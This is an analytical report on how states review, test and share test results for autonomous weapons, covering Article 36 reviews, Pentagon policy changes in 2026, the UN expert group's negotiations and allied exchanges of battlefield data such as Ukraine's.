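Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. It binds states that have joined the protocol, including Britain, Russia and China. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Its own directive still requires legal reviews, including when a military service intends to modify a weapon.

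Lawyers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. They do not have to consider every possible abuse. A soldier can shoot a prisoner with any rifle, but this does not make rifles unlawful. A rifle's expected effects are clear from its design and long experience. Lawyers reviewing a weapon that selects its own targets also need to know what it is likely to select. If the weapon uses a trained network, that information comes mostly from tests.

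Test reports are easy to misread. The Pentagon's manual calls for a model's precision, the share of its positive identifications that are correct, and its recall, the share of real targets that it finds. Suppose testers show the munition's network 1,000 images of radars and 1,000 of civilian radio masts, and it identifies 960 of the radars but mistakes 20 of the masts for radars. Its recall is 96 per cent and its precision is 98 per cent. A lawyer might wrongly conclude that only one attack in fifty would hit the wrong object.

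Now suppose the munition searches a region with 10 radars and 990 masts. At the same error rates, it would correctly identify about 10 radars and mistake about 20 masts for radars, so two in three attacks would be on masts. As in the example of Patriot's false alarms, only the mix of objects has changed. A lawyer who knew this would ask instead what share of civilian objects the network attacks, and how many such objects the approved area contains. In its recommendations on Pentagon testing, CNAS (2025) makes the related point that technical measures of performance may not correspond directly to performance in operations.

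Even a lawyer who reads the numbers correctly has no legal threshold to compare them with. A weapon is unlawful by nature if nobody can direct it at a specific military target, but the treaties do not specify how many errors make it unlawful. Engineers may wait for lawyers to name an acceptable error rate while lawyers wait for engineers to say whether the measured rate is good. They would do better to agree on test conditions and measures before testing starts. They could do this during the Pentagon's preliminary legal review, which takes place before development, when the test plan can still change.

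Article 36 does not require a state to publish its reviews, or even to disclose that it has carried one out. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a state is complying.

### Evidence of how the procedure works

The United States publishes its approval procedure but few of the results. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review since its introduction in 2012 (cited in Human Rights Watch, 2023). In January 2023 a Pentagon official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. The armed services may have built nothing that needed a review, used the exemptions, or kept the reviews secret. In any of these cases, outsiders have no evidence of how strict the reviewers are.

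One reason may have been that the old procedure was hard to follow. Experts interviewed by Breaking Defense (2023) thought that year's revision turned a vague process into one that officials could carry out. The revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and the working group, but it set no major new limits on what the services may develop.

Government auditors have since looked inside some programmes. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. They included weapons, and software for identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how officials on these projects answered the GAO's survey:

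- Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use.
- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, which date from 2021.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Testing is meant to find risks, so the six reports of risks are not necessarily worrying. The answers about monitoring are more troubling, because the directive requires a monitoring arrangement before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service. But some of the projects were at an early stage and several were not weapons, so the answers do not prove that anybody broke this rule. Ten projects are also a small sample. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent of all projects.

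The tenets have little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that they come from a memo, not a binding instruction. The division that helps to teach them was authorised in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled three posts by February 2026, and the GAO said the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. The auditors recommended that the Pentagon deal with the shortage and define more clearly the responsibilities of the office overseeing AI, and it agreed. Three people could hardly examine 300 projects in any depth, since even one working week per project would take them about two years to cover each project once.

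### Pressure to approve faster

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue a new version of the directive and ordered an annual review of it. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

One argument for frequent revision is that such rules quickly fall behind. The 2023 directive came out before much of the recent progress in AI, and the manual has a gap on reinforcement learning. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), however, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks a rapid update could pose to American troops and their allies. He asked how the Pentagon would limit those risks if the new version shortened testing, accelerated fielding or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker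 questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he was also worried about the compressed timetable for the rewrite.

A memo on counter-drone weapons illustrates how approval can be made faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth signed the memo on 28 September and issued a corrected copy in November. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should complete a review within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the paperwork continues.

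The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. This is reasonable, because a base without defences may lose people to a drone that an unapproved weapon would have stopped. But the reporting rules give officials who doubt the test data an incentive to approve anyway. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and if an official has not replied within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

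Officials must also use test results that another service has already accepted, if their commanders face the same threat. This avoids needlessly repeating tests of a warhead's safety, but a shared threat is not enough to justify reusing results for recognition software. A gun trained to pick out small drones over an empty desert range may do much worse on a coast full of gulls, even if the enemy flies the same drones in both places. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* notes that the memo does not authorise breaches of the law or compromises on safety. Many of these weapons would also be exempt from senior review because they defend bases under an operator's supervision, which leaves the tests and the ten-day legal review as the main checks on them.

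The number of weapons that need approval will probably grow. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It is supposed to reach its first operational capability by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon wants the command to have some of the powers of a military service, and plans to discuss with Congress the command's authority to acquire weapons. Usually, one organisation develops and tests a weapon and another uses it in combat. A command that did both could correct faults faster, but it would also be judging weapons that its own forces were waiting for. Special Operations Command already combines the two roles under the directive, but the new command would do so on a larger scale.

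### General-purpose models in weapons

The dispute that drew most attention in 2026 concerned general-purpose models, which companies train on broad data and customers use for many tasks. Early in the year, the Pentagon moved to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk. By October a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline carried with C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

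The June memorandum extended the policy. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reports that the memorandum bars a company from unilaterally withdrawing a deployed model from military use, even if the company has safety concerns. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

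Both sides could appeal to reliability. A commander cannot depend on a weapon whose supplier may switch off its software during a campaign. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that the armed forces deserve the most reliable AI in the world, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises that fielded systems will be "robust, steerable, controllable". But the developer may know better than anyone how its model fails. If it learns of a dangerous fault after deployment and cannot withdraw the model, it has to persuade the Pentagon to act.

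None of this is evidence of how a general-purpose model would perform in a weapon. The Pentagon's test documents are more informative on that point than either side's statements. The Department of Defense manual excludes generative AI, which includes models like Claude, because the procedures for testing it are not mature. The department's guidebook describes such testing as "still in its infancy". The reason it gives is that people often use these models for tasks quite different from those in their training. Testers have to establish both how well a model performs the task at hand and which other tasks it is unreliable for.

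An "any lawful use" clause in a contract settles what the customer may do with the model, but the directive still requires AI in weapons to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses. A service that wanted a general-purpose model to choose targets for the desert munition would therefore have to specify the radars, the area and the conditions, as for any other model, and then test it on images the developer had not seen. Such a test is unusually difficult here because the developer may have trained the model on a large part of the public internet. Without a full list of the training data, testers cannot be sure that any published photograph of a radar is new to the model.

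## What states have agreed about exchanging experience

The Pentagon's directive applies only to American weapons. A foreign army that buys one of them, or fights beside it, has to rely on what the United States chooses to reveal about its tests. The UN's expert group seemed to have this problem in mind in 2018, when it noted that experience with certification procedures "should be shared". The group went on discussing autonomous weapons until September 2026, but by December 2025 its working draft dealt with testing instead of certification, and with exchanges about legal reviews instead of shared experience.

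### From certification to testing

In 2019 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed the group's guiding principles, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* excerpts. Guiding Principle E covers legal reviews of new weapons, and in 2026 both the United States and Britain still preferred its wording to that of newer drafts. The group issued another report in 2023. The next year its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft known as the rolling text, which listed elements for a possible instrument but left open whether the instrument would be binding.

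The December 2025 version of the text by the GGE on LAWS has separate clauses on testing and exchange. Under the testing clause, states should ensure that people understand weapons' capabilities and limitations "in their expected use", partly by "conducting testing and evaluation, including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". The exchange clause is in the paragraph on legal reviews and encourages "the voluntary exchange of relevant practices between States".

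Testing a weapon does not certify it, because certification requires a decision by an authorised body. A state could comply with the December clause by testing the munition that hunts radars, finding that it attacks one farm truck in ten, and fielding it anyway. Another clause might stop the state from using it, because the draft prohibits the use of weapons whose effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) linked the two clauses in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), arguing that requirements such as predictability and reliability help to put the prohibition into practice. But the state that wants the weapon would still judge its own test results, against a standard the draft does not quantify.

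The range of situations also narrowed, from the "likely or intended" uses of 2018 to expected use alone. But the clause adds that people should understand the weapon's effects "in different circumstances", so a single set of conditions would hardly be enough.

The group defined the weapons more broadly than the Pentagon does. Before the group adopted its final report, its chair stated on the record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function. A munition exempt from the Pentagon's senior review because of its intended use would probably still fall within the UN text if its software can choose among a class of targets. That would make it harder for states to avoid the testing clause by describing a weapon's intended use narrowly.

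### What a simulation has to resemble

Delegations were still disputing the clause on simulations in the group's last week. The debate of 2 September is recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript produced by speech-recognition software. The software often omits the letters of subparagraphs and writes LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems) as "laws". The transcript is good evidence of each delegation's position, but its wording may contain small errors.

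By then the chair had suggested dropping the word "realistic" because delegations disagreed about what a realistic simulation was. He also explained that successive drafts had tried to limit testing to simulations so that no battleground would become a testing ground. Taken literally, that limit would prevent the live trials that engineers need to check a simulator. He presumably meant to rule out experiments in combat, not flights on a test range.

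The delegations offered several alternatives, some of them in a second United Nations transcript from the same day.

| Who | Wording or change they wanted | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, Australia and Ukraine | "Realistic" simulations | A crude simulator would not satisfy the clause |
| Russia | Testing "to assess their performance", including "within simulations in the operational environment" | States would have to measure performance, but the clause would set no standard for the simulator |
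| United Arab Emirates | Simulations of "anticipated operational conditions" | Each state would test for the conditions it anticipates |
| United Kingdom | Simulations only "when necessary" | A state could rely on live trials or other evidence |
| United States | Testing "to assess the reliability" of the weapon, linked to the legal rules on attack | Tests would have to cover how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets |

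Ukraine took the strongest position, saying that simulations "must reproduce the actual circumstances of use". Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Both demands are hard to meet for a weapon that recognises targets from images. Stop Killer Robots had objected in March that simulations could give only indications, even for simple weapons. The word "realistic" partly answers that objection, since a state would at least have to defend its simulator as realistic.

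The ICRC suggested a reference to representativeness, and Mexico and Singapore supported the suggestion. Representativeness differs from realism. A simulator might produce realistic pictures of trucks but show them all at noon, which would make the set unrepresentative. Another might get the mix of hours and weather right but draw the trucks badly. A simulation needs both qualities before testers can use its results to estimate a failure rate.

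The British proposal has a sound technical basis, because a simulation adds little if an army can test a simple weapon cheaply and often on a range. But the proposal would let each state decide when a simulation was necessary, and simulation is almost the only way to test a weapon in some dangerous situations, such as an attack near a crowded village.

The United States also objected to the clause's purpose. Its delegate said that humanitarian law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, and wanted to connect testing to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. This would make the tests more relevant to lawyers, but it would also make it easier for a state to argue that it had tested enough once its lawyers were satisfied, even if engineers still had doubts.

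### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

A neighbouring clause in the July 2026 draft caused more trouble. It required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, a standard that test results could fail to meet.

Pakistan's delegate explained the purpose of these four concepts most clearly, calling them the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability. In his account, a commander has to judge before an attack whether its effects will be lawful, and can do so only if the weapon's behaviour can be anticipated (predictability) and the weapon consistently behaves that way (reliability). After an attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish what happened and who was responsible.

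Suppose the desert munition attacks a farm truck. If it records its software version, sensor images and confidence scores, investigators can trace the attack to a particular decision by the software. They may still not be able to explain why the network gave the truck a high score. Testers can test reliability by counting failures, and traceability by trying to reconstruct a test flight from the records. Explainability is much harder to test, because nobody has agreed how good an explanation has to be.

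Several states opposed the clause because the words lacked agreed definitions. Russia said it still did not understand exactly what they meant or how to apply them, and offered to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates accepted an appropriate level of predictability and reliability but did not want the concepts to become absolute technical requirements. The United States said the clause raised "serious concerns", and kept only reliability in its own proposal. Britain said statements on responsible AI widely use the terms, but none has a distinct legal meaning. It added that "traceable" normally refers to reconstructing a system's data and decisions, not to identifying who is accountable, and suggested referring simply to explainability.

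Turkey objected to the chair's removal of the word "adequately" before "predictable and reliable". Its delegate said that "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems". Statistically, he is right, because no number of trials without a failure can show that the failure rate is zero. Australia, Britain, France and Singapore also wanted a word such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". The weakness of such a word is that each state would decide what was adequate, much as Pentagon officials decide how much confidence is sufficient.

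Mexico and Peru wanted to keep the terms, and Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user would want both. Stop Killer Robots considered all four necessary for meaningful human control.

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to a United Nations transcript of that day, he had kept the disputed terms and added an explanation of what they required. He had also softened the sentence before them, so that states would have to ensure only that a weapon could be understood, not that people understood it. Switzerland called the draft a "possible landing zone" and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. South Korea was ready to accept the text as it stood.

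The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, after members "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice that kept the official date at 4 September. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weaker provisions.

Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts are consistent with its report. A few days later, the chair presented the result to the committee preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the risk-reduction measures rested on a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood", and did not mention the four terms. Austria complained to the same committee about deleted paragraphs and "partly fundamental changes"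 that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. Neither speaker listed the deleted words, so their statements support Human Rights Watch's account but do not prove it. The group's report is document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 in the list kept by UNODA (2026).

Without the four terms, states have more freedom to decide what it means to understand a weapon. Suppose tests show that the munition wrongly attacks about one truck in a hundred and that nobody can tell which trucks are at risk. If the text required only that effects "can be understood", states could defend opposite views. One could say that it understands the weapon because it knows the error rate, and another could say that it does not, because it cannot anticipate any particular mistake.

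Human Rights Watch also reports that the references to design and development disappeared. Without them, states could more easily argue that the remaining measures apply only to finished weapons, when fixing a fault found in testing is usually slow and expensive.

### Updates and learning in use

The December 2025 draft limited reviews of modified weapons to changes with a "significant impact" on targeting or effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to remove "significant" because it allowed overly permissive readings. By early September the draft referred to a substantial impact instead. Britain preferred "material", which it considered more familiar to lawyers who review weapons, and the chair then adopted that word throughout the text.

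What states are supposed to measure matters more than the change of adjective. The American proposal would have required a review only if a change could make the weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially alter the circumstances in which it might lawfully be used. In the earlier example of a retrained network, the supported limit rose from 1 to 1.2 wrongful attacks in 1,000 scenes. An engineer would call that increase material, but a lawyer applying the American proposal might see no reason for a review, because so small a difference would rarely decide whether an attack was lawful.

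Russia considered one of the two subparagraphs on reviews superfluous and wanted to delete it. The subparagraph's letter is missing from the transcript, but the context suggests it was the one about modifications. Pakistan and Ukraine defended that subparagraph. Pakistan held that reviewing modifications matters more for autonomous weapons than for any earlier weapon.

The December draft covered learning in use under a different measure, which was meant to stop a weapon from "significantly" modifying its mission parameters without human intervention. Suppose a commander limits the munition to a rectangle of desert, eight hours and two types of radar. If it learned that radars often appear in the ninth hour and stayed in the air for them, it would have changed a parameter. It is less clear whether it would also have changed one if it lowered, from 0.8 to 0.7, the confidence score it needs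 for an attack. The commander did not set that number, but the munition would now attack more objects.

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in an online consultation in January raised concerns about the word "significantly". With that word in the text, a weapon could extend its search by a minute at a time, and each extension would look insignificant. The consultation was for observers, who include campaigners, international organisations and states outside the convention.

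A manufacturer could meet this measure by storing the mission parameters in a part of the software that the learning component cannot alter. Like a run-time monitor, this would not establish how well the weapon recognises radars after an update.

Turkey recorded its own interpretation on 4 September. It understood the measure to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand. This would seem to let a weapon keep learning, as long as it stayed within its assigned area, time and targets.

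### What states offered to exchange

The exchange clause caused much less argument than the testing clauses, probably because it doesn't require anyone to do anything. The December draft repeats the two limits from 2018, national security and proprietary information, almost word for word, but the group changed what they apply to.

The 2018 sentence concerned experience with certification procedures, which could include what went wrong. The phrase "relevant practices" appears in a paragraph on legal reviews, so it mainly means how a state carries out its reviews. For example, an army could explain that its lawyers see the results of tests on images the developer never had. It would not have to disclose that a particular munition mistook 20 of 1,000 radio masts for radars. Information about the procedure can help another state improve its own, but only the test result could warn that state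 about a weapon it was about to buy.

In the September debate, Pakistan called the clause properly balanced and did not want it changed in either direction. The United Arab Emirates considered the two limits very important because they protected sensitive technology and kept the exchange voluntary. Britain was the most positive, and its delegate thought this clause gave the paragraph its particular value because exchanging practice could build international confidence in the standards states apply to legal reviews.

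Shortly before the report's adoption, Turkey's delegate said that nothing in its text should be read as "requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to a United Nations transcript. She asked for the statement to appear on the convention's official website. She also said that the text created no new legal obligations and should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

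The statement gives Turkey's reading of the report and does not bind other states. The December draft contained no duty to share any of the things Turkey listed, so the statement mainly guards against future interpretations. Those things matter to an outside examiner, however, who needs the source code to inspect the fixed rules that limit where a weapon may fire, and who would find it difficult to know whether a test image is new to the model without the training data. Turkey did not mention test results, descriptions of failures or test methods, so states that share its view could still exchange these voluntarily.

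Importing states have the most to lose from a voluntary system. A country that buys an autonomous weapon may have to review the weapon's legality but lack the test range, images and specialists to produce its own evidence. Armenia regretted that the September draft did not deal with the responsible transfer of military technology with autonomous capabilities. Until 3 September, the draft had contained a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Turkey asked for it to be deleted, arguing that it would affect national procurement and industrial policy, and the chair removed it. The paragraph would have given buyers a stronger reason to ask for the seller's test results, but no right to see them.

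States can discuss possible uses of a weapon without disclosing anything about their own weapons. During the September session, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research held four workshops for delegates, based on a published collection of scenarios. The scenarios describe realistic operations in wars between states and in civil wars, and each comes with questions about humanitarian law. The institute designed them for legal analysis, but testers from different countries could also use such a collection to check whether they had overlooked a situation. It could not replace a test, because it contains no images or error rates.

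### Who wanted firmer duties

In the December draft, states "should" test their weapons, but parts of the text on existing law use "must". Acheson reports that some participants in the January consultation wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be obligations. Stop Killer Robots also wanted every provision that prevents harm to become a legal requirement. Ukraine asked for "must" in the paragraphs on reducing bias, arguing that armed forces have a duty to take precautions.

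Opponents wanted the opposite change in several places. The United States would not accept "must" in the paragraph on legal reviews, and Turkey asked for "should" instead. Neither state is a party to Additional Protocol I. Russia rejected a duty to have internal mechanisms for investigating incidents, calling it interference in domestic affairs. Pakistan replied that the paragraph left each state free to design its own mechanisms.

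The ICRC proposed another way to strengthen the text, which would also have reduced the amount of testing. It wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and to ban those that target people. It gave the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. Tests can show how reliably a weapon recognises a bus, but the bus looks the same throughout, so better recognition would not enable the weapon to determine when it may attack. Excluding such targets would remove this problem, which testing cannot solve. The restriction had appeared in earlier drafts but not in the July 2026 draft.

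At the group's March session, Belgium warned against deleting paragraphs merely to reach consensus (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Supporters of a treaty nevertheless accepted the final report. Austria regretted the report's low ambition but thought it a solid basis for negotiations. By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. These included 70 of the convention's 128 members, or about 55 per cent.

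### The 2026 Review Conference

The convention's members decide by consensus, so a majority is not enough. The expert group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse its list of elements and decide how the work should continue. Before the conference met in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The attempt failed, and AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules.

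The new mandate is still stronger than the old one in one respect, because the next group is to develop an instrument, while the earlier group had to formulate elements of one. Anews reports that the next group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

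Whether the agreement is legally binding will matter more for the clause on testing than for the clause on exchange. If a binding protocol required testing, other states could accuse a government of a breach for fielding an untested weapon, although they would need some evidence of what it had tested. The same words in a political document would give them only a standard to appeal to. But even a binding treaty that encourages voluntary exchange would leave each state free to share nothing. Any member that opposed firmer wording in September can block it again, since the next group will also work by consensus.

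## What test results reveal and how experience is shared

The exchange clause that states drafted in Geneva lets each state decide what to disclose. To decide, officials need to know how an enemy or a competing manufacturer could use a piece of test information, and how another country's testers could use it.

### From procedures to model weights

The table lists seven kinds of information about the munition that hunts radars in the desert, from the least to the most sensitive.

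| Information | What an enemy or competitor would learn | What another tester would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures, such as who approves a test plan | Almost nothing about any weapon | A process to copy |
| Scenario categories, such as decoys or dust | What the testers thought of, and so what they may have missed | Conditions missing from its own list |
| Metrics, such as wrongful attacks per flight | What the army considers important | Results that it can compare with its own |
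| Aggregate results | How good the weapon is and, if broken down, where it is weakest | A warning before buying, and a standard to beat |
| Failure cases | A way to defeat the weapon | A test to repeat at once |
| Training data | Gaps in the training, the quality of the sensors, and a collection that cost years of work | Real images for its own tests |
| Model weights | A working copy to study, attack or use | The ability to repeat every test of the model |

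Procedures are the easiest to publish. The Department of Defense cleared its 2025 test guidebook for unlimited public release. An enemy can learn from it that American testers should search for worst cases, but not which ones they have found. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, 2024), also public, summarises a panel at a military AI summit in Seoul and stresses that testers need good ways of explaining their results to the people who use a system or decide on its use. Any army can act on that advice without knowing about another army's weapons.

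Testers can gain more from exchanging lists of scenarios. Suppose one army has listed 40 conditions that might confuse the munition and an ally has listed 30, with 24 on both lists. Together they have 46. They can also estimate how many they have both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. The first army listed 24 of the ally's 30 conditions, or 80 per cent. If it also listed 80 per cent of all such conditions, there are about 50 in total, and about four are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things. An enemy who obtained the lists would also look for gaps, and would try to build a type of decoy that neither list included.

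States can share their metrics without revealing much, and testers who use different metrics cannot compare results. If one army counts wrongful attacks per vehicle and another counts them per flight, one of two equally dangerous munitions can seem much safer than the other. The problem exists even within one country. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI.

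An aggregate result becomes more sensitive the further the army breaks it down. If the munition finds 90 per cent of radars in clear air and 50 per cent in dust, and dust is present in 30 per cent of flights, it finds 78 per cent overall. An enemy can do little with the overall figure, but with the separate figures it would know to move its radars when dust is blowing. Another tester needs the separate figures too. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, models trained on its combat data help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. Without the conditions or the rate of false alarms, that number is of little use to the Russian army or to a foreign tester.

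Training data and weights let an enemy look for weaknesses in the model. With the training images, the enemy could see that none of them show snow, or train a similar model and look for pictures that fool it. With the weights, it could look for such pictures using the original model. The step-by-step search that found the munition's fault in at most 85 simulated runs would work just as well for an enemy.

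### Why failure cases are so useful and so dangerous

The munition's fault with a certain decoy at dusk in fog, discussed earlier, appears in one in 200 random scenarios. Testers who know nothing about the fault need to run 598 random scenarios for a 95 per cent chance of encountering it. If the munition's owner tells them which conditions cause it, they need only one scenario. An enemy who gets this information saves as much effort, because instructions for reproducing the fault on a test range can also be used to cause it in battle.

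A model's weights are more sensitive overall, since an enemy could use them to find many such faults. But finding them takes engineers, computers and time, while a crew that has heard about the decoy can put one out the same evening.

The owner can reduce the danger by describing the fault less exactly. If eight factors have five settings each, there are 7,000 ways to combine the settings of any three factors. If the owner reveals only that the fault involves the type of decoy, the time of day and the weather, 125 combinations remain. Testers with the same munition and an adequate simulator could try them all in a morning. An enemy without the munition would have to arrange each combination on the ground and wait for an attack, which could take four months at one attack a day. A vague warning therefore helps testers much more than the enemy, unless the enemy has captured a munition that failed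 to explode and can test it in a laboratory.

The owner could also repair the fault before publishing the details. This is common practice for ordinary software, but it is less safe for a trained model. Retraining may correct the error on the images that engineers tested but not on similar ones, and older versions may stay in service for years.

Images that fool one network often fool others trained for the same task. Allies therefore have good reason to want each other's failure cases, which may apply to their own weapons. A leak from one army could also expose weaknesses in the weapons of several others.

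### Classification, export control and ownership

If an army discovers that its munition attacks radio masts, it may face three barriers to warning an ally that has bought the same model.

The test report may be classified, but officials can usually release it to a named ally or share it without the most sensitive details, such as the seeker's range. They decide by weighing the harm that disclosure would do to national security.

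Export controls can apply even to an unclassified report. American arms-export rules cover technical information needed to test a weapon, and showing it to a foreign engineer inside the United States can count as an export. The army or the manufacturer would then need a licence or an exemption. In 2024 the United States exempted many transfers to Britain and Australia, but the exemption did not declassify any report or give the government new rights to a company's data.

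Those rights are a separate problem, because the army may not own the information. Under American purchasing rules, the government's rights depend largely on who paid for the development. If the manufacturer developed the recognition software at its own expense, the government normally gets only narrow rights to use it and cannot freely pass it on. The army may never have received the training images. It could then tell its ally that the munition attacks masts but be unable to supply the material that would explain why.

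An army can settle data ownership most cheaply before it signs the contract, while manufacturers are still competing for the order. It can also collect its own test images, which it can then show to an ally without a manufacturer's permission. The Pentagon already requires an independent test set that developers never see.

### What allies share

States mostly publish procedures. Blanchard and Goussac (2025) recount in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a UN human rights expert called for transparency in legal reviews of robotic weapons as early as 2013. The United States has since published its rules for such reviews but does not share the reviews of particular weapons.

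In February 2023, NATO's review board for data and AI began developing a certification standard to help companies and institutions check that their AI projects comply with international law and the alliance's values. The board hoped to finish it that year. A common standard could make it easier for allies to understand each other's certificates. But a certificate records that a system passed, and an ally planning to use the system somewhere else would still need to know where it nearly failed.

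Australia, Britain and the United States shared far more in April 2023, in a trial in England under their defence pact, AUKUS. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries detected and tracked military targets together. The partners exchanged AI models and retrained them during flights. Sharing a working model normally means sharing its weights, so the partners were apparently willing to share the most sensitive item in the table. The three are close allies that have shared intelligence for decades. Their public announcement gave no error rates that other countries could learn from.

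In July 2025 Brave1, a Ukrainian state-backed defence technology organisation, invited foreign companies to send new weapons for testing at the front. The companies would train Ukrainian soldiers online and receive reports on how the weapons performed. These reports give a manufacturer evidence that no test range can supply, but other armies learn nothing unless the manufacturer passes them on. In an agreement that year, the UK government arranged for British firms to receive technology data sets from the front line. It said drone technology was changing every six weeks on average.

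### Ukraine's combat data

Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced in January 2026 that Ukraine would let allies train their software on its combat data. He had described the data as one of the country's "cards" in negotiations, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. The cabinet approved the arrangement in March (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data*, 2026). Partnerships followed with Germany in April and Britain in August.

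British companies will use Avengers AI Labs, a platform that holds more than five million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, infantry, drones and other objects. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine removes identifying details and releases the data after a delay to avoid endangering people who are still fighting. The companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the data set. Britain invited up to a dozen firms to propose uses, especially for systems that must work without reliable communications or satellite navigation.

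This arrangement lets a partner learn from sensitive data without owning a copy. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes a similar but separate system, the Dataroom, where Ukrainian companies can train and validate their algorithms. More than 100 companies had access by June. *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the public documents do not specify data rights or commercial terms. Those terms matter because a trained model can retain information about its training images after it leaves the perimeter.

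The delay also makes the images less useful. If drones change every six weeks, a three-month delay would make the newest images about two generations old. That may be acceptable for recognising tanks, which change slowly, but much less so for recognising drones.

The data also come from one war. Antoniuk reports that the first product of the British partnership is supposed to protect a defence site in Britain from protesters and people gathering intelligence. People near a British base look and behave very differently from infantry in eastern Ukraine, so a good score on Ukrainian images would be weak evidence of how often the system would raise false alarms there. A defence source told Janes that Britain is also considering using the data to identify targets (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*). For that purpose, testers would want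 to know whether the data set includes civilian vehicles and cases in which earlier models were wrong. Public descriptions of the data mostly list military objects.

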